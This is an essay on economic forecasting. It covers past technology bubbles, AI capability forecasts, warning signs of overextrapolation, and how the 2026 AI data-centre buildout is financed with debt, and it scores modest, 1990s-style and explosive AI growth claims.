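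Paul Krugman's forecast about the internet is the best known of the three. In a 1998 magazine article called "Why Most Economists' Predictions Are Wrong", Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. He was disputing Metcalfe's law, which says that a network's value grows with the number of possible connections between its users. Doubling the number of users roughly quadruples those connections, but Krugman objected that "most people have nothing to say to each other".

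This objection was sound. Andrew Odlyzko, who traced the false claim about internet traffic, later argued that Metcalfe's law greatly exaggerates the value of large networks. But a network can be very valuable even if most of its possible connections are worthless, because each user needs only a few good ones. People also used the internet to search, shop and watch films, which they could do without having anything to say to each other. Krugman later said that he meant the article to be provocative. The article was less wrong about economic growth than about the internet's importance, since American productivity growth was already slowing in 2005.

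Anyone can make pessimists look foolish by picking three bad forecasts, as others have done with optimists. Krugman also correctly warned of a housing bubble in 2005. Robert Gordon's doubts about the "new economy" looked wrong for several years, then much better founded. Only studies that choose their cases before looking at the results can fairly estimate how often each side is right.

### Which inventions produced bubbles

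Goldfarb and Kirsch used old newspapers and share prices to find out which of 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 had set off speculation. Radio had a clear boom and bust. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Television and the telephone had smaller swings, while insulin, which saved many children's lives, had none.

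They identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- People don't know which companies will profit from the invention, or how.
- Investors can buy shares in companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it.
- There is a simple, exciting story about its future.
- Many inexperienced people are investing.

Insulin did not meet the second condition, because its main American producer, Eli Lilly, sold many other drugs and did not offer shares to the public until 1952.

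Electric lighting shows the importance of the last condition most clearly. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland in 1879, but wealthy local businessmen financed his company privately and there was no bubble. In London, where small investors could buy shares cheaply and pay up to two weeks later, companies using Brush's system and its rivals attracted £7 million in the first five months of 1882, before share prices collapsed. The technology was the same in both cities, so a bubble is poor evidence about whether an invention is any good.

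Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang (2026) argue in *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive* that some bubbles help long-term growth. The London bubble probably did harm. Parliament passed a restrictive law afterwards, and much of the city stayed dark into the 1890s.

Goldfarb and Kirsch's theory of bubbles is partly circular. They call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if many novices invested and there was a story to attract them, so two of their four causes are built into the definition. They did test the theory on 30 more recent technologies, and they acknowledge that some inventions met the conditions without producing a bubble.

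*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* defines a bubble more loosely, as a rapid rise in the share price of an innovation's developer followed by a fall. It reports bubbles in 73% of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. More radical inventions had larger bubbles. Investors who bought at the start of the bubble and held until the end still did better than the market.

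That last result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the sample contains only inventions that turned out to be major, and an investor in 1900 could not have known which ones those would be. For the same reason, neither study can show how often an exciting technology fails.

### How often soaring shares crash

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, avoided this problem by selecting cases using only information investors had at the time. They were testing the economist Eugene Fama's argument that nobody can reliably identify a bubble in advance. They found every American industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were merely recovering from a slump.

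In 21 of the 40 cases, the industry's shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years, which is the study's threshold for a crash. The figure for a randomly chosen two-year period comes from Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017).

| Industry's gain over two years, above the market's | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| Any (random period) | 14% |
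| 50 points | 20% |
| 100 points | 53% |
| 150 points | 80% |

Sceptics are therefore right that a very steep rise is dangerous. But average returns after these run-ups were about the same as the market's. Suppose the market rises 20% in two years. If half of the soaring industries fall 40% and the other half gain 80%, their average return is also 20%. In one rarely retold case, health care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by over 65% a year for three more years.

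Crashes are also hard to time. In the 21 cases that did crash, prices rose another 30% on average after the industry first met the test, and took an average of six months to peak. A sceptic who bet against the shares immediately could have run out of money before the crash.

The 53% figure is less precise than it looks. If the 40 cases were independent, the true chance could plausibly be between about 37% and 68%. But four of them were parts of the dot-com boom and several others belonged to the boom of 1929, so the real range is wider. Still, Greenwood and colleagues found a similarly raised risk of crashes in other countries.

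Goldfarb and Kirsch show how early a warning can be. When their book came out in 2019, Goldfarb told a university news site that a bubble was "certainly" forming in machine learning, particularly in self-driving cars, and that Tesla was overvalued (Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*). Kirsch advised readers in the same interview not to believe the book. Over the next six years, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia rose more than thirtyfold and Tesla's rose more than tenfold.

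### Doubts about what AI can do

Recent sceptics of AI's abilities have a much worse record than sceptics of share prices. When Epoch AI released the first problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI would not solve the hardest ones for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch added a still harder level, Tier 4, and the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

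The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, by the company's own figures. This improvement is harder to dismiss than progress in mathematics, which arguably suits computers because the answers are easy to check.

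Forecasters with good records have also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters chosen for their past accuracy gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In an earlier contest, forecasters expected the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50%.

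Optimists have been wrong too, especially about machines that have to work in the physical world. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, and there were none. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and he was off by decades. But people who expected rapid AI progress in office work and mathematics in the 2020s have mostly been right.

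These results are about capability, and growth depends on much more. Suppose a firm would pay a freelancer $600 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $60. If the attempt fails, the firm hires the freelancer after all. Its average saving is the success rate times $600, minus $80:

| Success rate | Average saving per project |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | −$65 |
| 21% | $46 |
| 41.3% | $168 |

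At the 2025 success rate, the firm would have done better not to use AI. It breaks even at a success rate of about 13%, so rapid progress can have no economic effect for a while and then suddenly start to matter. But a saving of $168 is only 28% of the price. If projects like this made up 2% of the economy's costs, the total gain would be about 0.6%.

The benchmark results weaken low-growth forecasts that assume AI will stop improving or can only help with simple tasks, but they do little to weaken those based on bottlenecks, regulation or slow adoption.

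### Does AI have a precedent?

Some optimists reject the comparison with earlier booms because railways, motors and computers could not do research. If AI can, the past may be as poor a guide as it was in 1750. Someone in that year who had studied the previous thousand years would have predicted almost no growth in living standards, and would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

Sceptics usually reply that people said the same in earlier booms, as Hoover's committee had already noticed in 1929. In the late 1990s, business students told one of their professors that profit was no longer a relevant measure. In February 2000 the online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion, about 257 times its 1999 revenue of $30 million, and it closed in March 2001.

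Repeated false claims of a new era are a fairly weak reason to doubt the next one. If people wrongly claimed in all five earlier booms that the old patterns no longer applied, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next such claim is true as (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 14%. The rule assumes that we know nothing else about AI, and evidence that AI can already do research should raise the figure. Krugman points out that any transformative technology is by definition new, but he still thinks earlier ones are informative. He later wrote in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026) that historical patterns would "probably" apply to AI, though he was less sure than he had been about housing.

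A technology's novelty also supports some new-era claims much better than others. If AI can replace researchers, the history of railways is a poor guide to how fast the economy could grow. That history is still useful for judging share prices, because AI companies can compete away their profits just as railway companies did. Krugman thinks this is already happening because of cheap Chinese models.

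The journalist Derek Thompson argued in March 2026 that AI revenue has surged along with spending, whereas in earlier booms companies usually built too much and revenue arrived too slowly. This is a real difference from eToys, and Anthropic's shares cost about 26 times its revenue, compared with 257 times for eToys. Fast revenue growth does not rule out a crash, though. Greenwood and colleagues found that in America, sales growth did not help to distinguish the industries that crashed from those that kept rising.

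Investors have become less confident since Thompson wrote. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reports that by 6 November falling AI shares had pushed the Nasdaq into a correction, a drop of at least 10% from its peak. On 4 December Nvidia fell by nearly 8% after a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets (Inquisitr, *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide*, 2026).

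Believing that AI has no precedent may make a bubble more likely. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, says bubbles tend to form around technologies that people call transformative from the beginning (Tech Brew, *What history tells us about an AI bubble*, 2025). Such technologies can still prove transformative. The economist Jared Bernstein told Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, that AI was probably a bubble but was also likely to raise productivity significantly. Amazon's shares fell 94% after the dot-com boom and took nearly ten years to recover, but they later rose to 41 times their old peak.

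## Warning signs of overextrapolation

Many of the claims that failed had faults people could have noticed at the time. Each of the eight questions below is about one such fault, and a "yes" is a warning sign.

1. Are people reading a level effect as a growth effect? A district gets its first railway only once, and the public discovers the web only once. Growth that comes from adoption slows when most people have adopted.
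2. Is it impossible to trace the key growth figure to a current measurement? The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days lasted for years because people cited each other instead of looking for the data.
3. Does the forecast come from people who sell the product or the shares?
4. Does the defence rest on something nobody can measure? Better management and hidden investment may be real, but an optimist can assume as much of either as the argument needs.
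5. Are people applying a gain in one part to the whole? Cheap uranium did not make electricity cheap, and cheap electricity would not have made everything else cheap.
6. Has the condition that drove the trend changed? Von Foerster's population formula failed because parents stopped having more children as they got richer.
7. Has nobody said by what date the claim could fail?
8. Is borrowed money paying for the construction or the shares?

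Debt is poor evidence that a claim is false, because companies can borrow recklessly to build something the world turns out to need. It mainly affects how much damage a failure would do, so the totals below exclude the debt question.

### How the old booms score

People made many claims in each boom, so the scores depend on which claim one picks. These are the five in the table:

- 1840s: Britain needs at least 20,000 miles of railway, and traffic will soon pay for them.
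- 1920s: Share prices have reached a permanently high plateau (Irving Fisher).
- 1960s: Economists know how to prevent recessions.
- 1990s: Internet traffic doubles every 100 days, so companies can hardly lay too much fibre.
- 1996: Productivity is growing faster than the official figures show. This was Alan Greenspan's judgement, and it proved right.

"Partly" counts as half.

| Warning sign | 1840s | 1920s | 1960s | 1990s | 1996 (right) |
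|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level effect read as growth effect | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Key figure not traceable | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast comes from sellers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Defence rests on the unmeasurable | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Part applied to the whole | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Driving condition has changed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
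| No date for failure | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Total out of seven | 4 | 4½ | 2½ | 5 | 2 |
| Debt | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Some of these answers are debatable. Fisher was a professor, but he owned millions of dollars in shares. The economists of the 1960s had no shares to sell, though they were in a sense promoting their own advice. The condition that changed in the 1920s was cheap credit, because the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since early 1928. In the 1960s it was low inflation, which had let the government stimulate the economy freely. Inflation rose from under 2% in 1965 to more than 5% in 1969.

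Debt as a warning sign applies only partly to the British railway boom of the 1840s, because the companies raised most of their money from shares. But investors usually paid a small deposit and had to pay the rest whenever the company asked for it, so many had in effect bought on credit.

### How reliable the signs are

The table makes the signs look more reliable than they would be in practice, because they come from famous failures that the table includes. Even with that advantage, the list barely separates the mistaken confidence of the 1960s, which has two and a half warning signs, from Greenspan's correct judgement, which has two.

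Both of Greenspan's false alarms came from his belief that the official statistics were wrong, a belief that no published figure could support. Someone who trusted only published figures would have raised interest rates in 1996, and many people might have lost their jobs needlessly.

These warning signs would also have wrongly flagged US Steel, which was solidly profitable for decades. In 1901 J. P. Morgan was selling the shares himself, nobody could measure the future benefits of the merger, and he gave no date by which they should appear. The company also carried debt, with bonds making up about $300 million of its $1.4 billion capitalisation.

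Asking the right questions doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Hoover's committee raised several of them in its 1929 report and was still far too hopeful.

The signs also differ in how useful they are. A sign is useful only if it is more common among claims that fail than among claims that hold. Suppose sellers make 90% of the claims that fail but also 80% of those that hold, since companies advertise good products too. Someone who gave a claim a 50% chance of failing should raise that to only 53% after learning that a seller made it. But if 30% of failed claims and only 5% of sound ones rest on a figure nobody can trace, finding such a figure should raise the chance from 50% to 86%. I made up these percentages because nobody has collected the real ones, but the difference between the two signs is probably real.

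A changed condition is the only warning sign that appears in all four failures and not in 1996. It is also the hardest to judge at the time. Even Jorgenson and his colleagues, who had noticed the change by 2008, gave it too little weight.

The same questions work on pessimists, such as Alvin Hansen, who treated the low birth rate of the Depression as permanent.

### Why debt makes a crash worse

In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor compared share and housing bubbles in 17 countries over about 140 years. They counted a bubble when inflation-adjusted prices rose unusually far above trend and later fell by more than 15% within three years. They separated the bubbles that came with rapid growth in bank lending from those that came without it, and followed the economy through the recession and recovery.

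Bubbles without a lending boom did fairly little harm. When lending had grown quickly, recessions were deeper and recoveries slower. Housing bubbles financed by credit did the most damage.

In the United States, only a mild recession followed the dot-com crash. House prices fell much less after 2006, in percentage terms, than stock prices had in that crash, but their fall led to the worst recession since the 1930s because households had borrowed to buy the houses and banks had borrowed to make the loans.

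Borrowing can spread losses from owners to lenders. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and later turns out to be worth $60 million. If the owners paid cash, they bear the whole $40 million loss. If they put in $20 million and borrowed $80 million, they lose their entire $20 million and the lender loses another $20 million, a quarter of its loan.

Suppose the lender is a bank with $1 billion of loans and $100 million of its own capital, and a tenth of its loans are to data centres like this one. It loses $25 million, a quarter of its capital. To get back to $1 of capital for every $10 of loans, it has to cut lending by about $225 million, and most of the borrowers it turns away will have nothing to do with AI.

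The study has limits as a guide to 2026. Its sample includes few stock bubbles that coincided with a lending boom. Lenders may also lend most freely when everyone is overconfident, in which case some of the effects attributed to debt come from overconfidence. And the study's definition of a bubble requires prices to have fallen already, so nobody can use it to predict a crash.

### Who finances the AI buildout

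Until 2026 the largest technology companies paid for most of their data centres from their own earnings, but they are now borrowing on a large scale. The Fed first examined this in its November 2026 report on financial stability. The figures come from Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, and the shares assume a GDP of $32 trillion.

| Obligation | Amount | Share of American GDP |
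|---|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | over $680 billion | 2% |
| All such public debt outstanding | over $1.1 trillion | 3% |
| Leases that seven large companies have signed but not started | over $1 trillion | 3% |
| The same companies' guarantees and purchase commitments | over $2 trillion | 6% |

Companies issued only $130 billion of this debt in all of 2023. Its share of investment-grade borrowing by companies outside finance rose from less than 6% to about 31% over the same period. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a lower market estimate, but notes that the Fed's figure leaves out some private placements.

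The companies' cash flows show the change. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon's business brought in $42.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet and Oracle also spent more than they took in, Alphabet by $9.1 billion. Still, bonds probably paid for well under half of the investment. EconoTimes reports that these three companies, Meta and Microsoft together issued at most $296 billion of bonds in 2026. Four of the five alone had planned to invest about $650 billion.

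The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $8 billion for a data centre but has little money of its own. A large technology company signs a long lease, and lenders finance the building because they trust the tenant. The technology company has borrowed nothing, but it will owe rent even if the building stands empty. Companies also promise to buy computing capacity whether or not they use it, and to make up the difference if chips lose more value than expected.

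These commitments are ordinary running costs if AI demand is strong, but they behave much like debt if it is weak. Adding them to the debt would overstate the danger, because some payments are many years away and the Fed did not discount them. The commitments also partly protect lenders, since Microsoft is more likely than a start-up to pay its rent.

Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the developers' debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, private lenders and electricity utilities. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that investors may sell in a panic if they can't tell who bears the risk. According to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), suppliers' investments in their own customers also make it hard to tell how much real demand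 there is.

Some officials are calmer. John Williams, who heads the New York Fed, told Reuters in the summer that he did not see a bubble and was not very worried about the borrowing, because the companies doing it had high earnings (The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026)). Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculated that the housing boom reached 6.6% of GDP at its height, more than twice the share that the AI buildout has reached.

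The comparison with housing is even more reassuring for debt than for construction. American home mortgage debt roughly doubled between 2001 and 2007, rising by more than $5 trillion, or over a third of GDP at the time. Relative to GDP, public debt for AI is about a tenth of that increase.

The United States isn't having a lending boom by the measure that Jordà and his colleagues used. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, notes that household and business debt are falling relative to GDP and that banks have nearly as much capital as ever. But that measure covers bank loans, and AI companies borrow largely through bonds and private funds. A bond fund whose bonds lose value can pass the loss to its investors and doesn't have to cut its lending as a bank does. That should make a crash less damaging, unless the funds have borrowed from banks.

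The trend in AI borrowing is less reassuring than its current level. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expects AI-linked borrowing to pass $800 billion for 2026 and says disappointing returns could cause a large fall in share prices (EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026)). *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $3 trillion of AI investment worldwide through 2028, half of it financed with outside money. Williams also gave his opinion before Amazon reported spending so much more than it earned.

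As of late 2026, the answer to the question about debt is therefore "partly", though on present trends it could become "yes" within a year or two.

### Three claims about AI

AI optimists make claims of very different sizes, and a warning about one may not apply to another. The table scores three:

- Modestly faster growth: AI adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade.
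- A 1990s-style boom: AI adds about 1.5 points a year for most of a decade.
- Explosive growth: the economy comes to grow by 20 to 30% a year within a few decades.

| Warning sign | Modestly faster | 1990s-style boom | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level effect read as growth effect | No | No | Partly |
| Key figure not traceable | No | No | No |
| Forecast comes from sellers | No | Partly | Yes |
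| Defence rests on the unmeasurable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Part applied to the whole | No | Partly | Yes |
| Driving condition has changed | No | Yes | Yes |
| No date for failure | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Total out of seven | ½ | 4 | 5 |
| Debt | Partly | Partly | Partly |

None of the three relies on a number as bad as the 100-day doubling. The official productivity figures are public, and Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all explained how they made their estimates. That is an improvement on 1998, even though AI companies are evaluating themselves.

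#### Modestly faster growth

The modest claim doesn't depend on any new law of economics. If AI cut costs by 30% on tasks that account for 13% of the economy's costs, productivity would rise by about 4%, or 0.4 points a year over ten years. Many who expect a gain of roughly this size are academics who aren't selling anything.

A claim of a 0.4-point change is weak because hardly any result could refute it. With ordinary quarterly noise, economists would need almost forty years of data to detect a change that small, so studies of particular firms and tasks would have to settle the question instead.

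Many of the builders could go bankrupt even if this claim is right. An extra 0.4 points a year would raise American output by 2% after five years, a gain of about $640 billion a year. That is less than the roughly $700 billion a year that investors in data centres would need from customers. If output in the rest of the world also rose by 2%, investors would need a little under a third of the total gain, which is possible but ambitious. A 1990s-style boom would raise American output by about $2.5 trillion after five years, and the investors' share would then look ordinary. Many lenders are therefore counting on a bigger effect than the modest claim implies, whether or not they realise it.

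#### A 1990s-style boom

The most serious warning sign for this claim is that a condition has changed, since hardware has been getting more expensive instead of cheaper. Readers who think the falling price of finished AI work matters more would answer "no" to whether the condition has changed, which lowers the total to three.

The reliance on things nobody can measure is harder to fix. Some optimists say hidden investment explains the lack of a clear break in productivity. Gomes argues that nobody can know how much of the 1990s boom America would have missed if Greenspan had kept raising rates. Inflation eventually shows when interest rates are too low, but no statistic records an invention that a company never developed.

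Gomes is right about this asymmetry, and it is a reason for the Fed to be careful. But the same argument applies to any investment boom, including the one in which companies laid unnecessary fibre cable, so it can't help to show that the current one is worth protecting.

Supporters of this claim could easily give a date by which the rise should be visible. A rise of 1.5 points should stand out from the noise after about eleven quarters. If the boom begins in 2027, the official figures should show it by the end of 2029. If they don't, supporters should lower their estimate.

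Kevin Warsh and Kevin Hassett, the best-known people to talk about an AI boom, don't sell AI, but much of their evidence comes from executives who do or who have told shareholders that AI is saving them money. Some of the largest reported gains are among software engineers, so the warning sign of applying results from one part of the economy to the whole is partly present.

#### Explosive growth

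The prediction of explosive growth shows as many warning signs as the claim about internet traffic. Two of its most prominent advocates, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, run AI companies. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chances of such growth at about even, later helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Tom Davidson, who put the chances at 30%, is an exception because he worked for a philanthropic foundation.

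The claim also depends on how well AI could do the last few per cent of tasks that now need people, which nobody can measure in advance. Fast progress in software research is the trend most easily extrapolated to the whole economy. The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads can rise from 26% to 100% only once, so some of the current acceleration in research may be a one-time gain.

The warning about a changed condition requires more care to apply. The old link between output and population has ended, which is a good reason to ignore curves fitted to the distant past. But the main argument for explosive growth is that AI can replace that link. The warning signs are meant to identify people who extend a trend without a reason, and these optimists have given one, which may or may not be right.

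People who expect growth to stay near 2% are extrapolating too. Growth has been that steady while only people could do research. If AI takes over most research, the condition behind their forecast will have changed as well.

A date would help here more than anywhere else. Musk gave one but Amodei did not, and "this century" is too distant to be much use. Growth of 20% would be obvious within a quarter or two of starting, but without a deadline, anyone can keep claiming that it is still coming.
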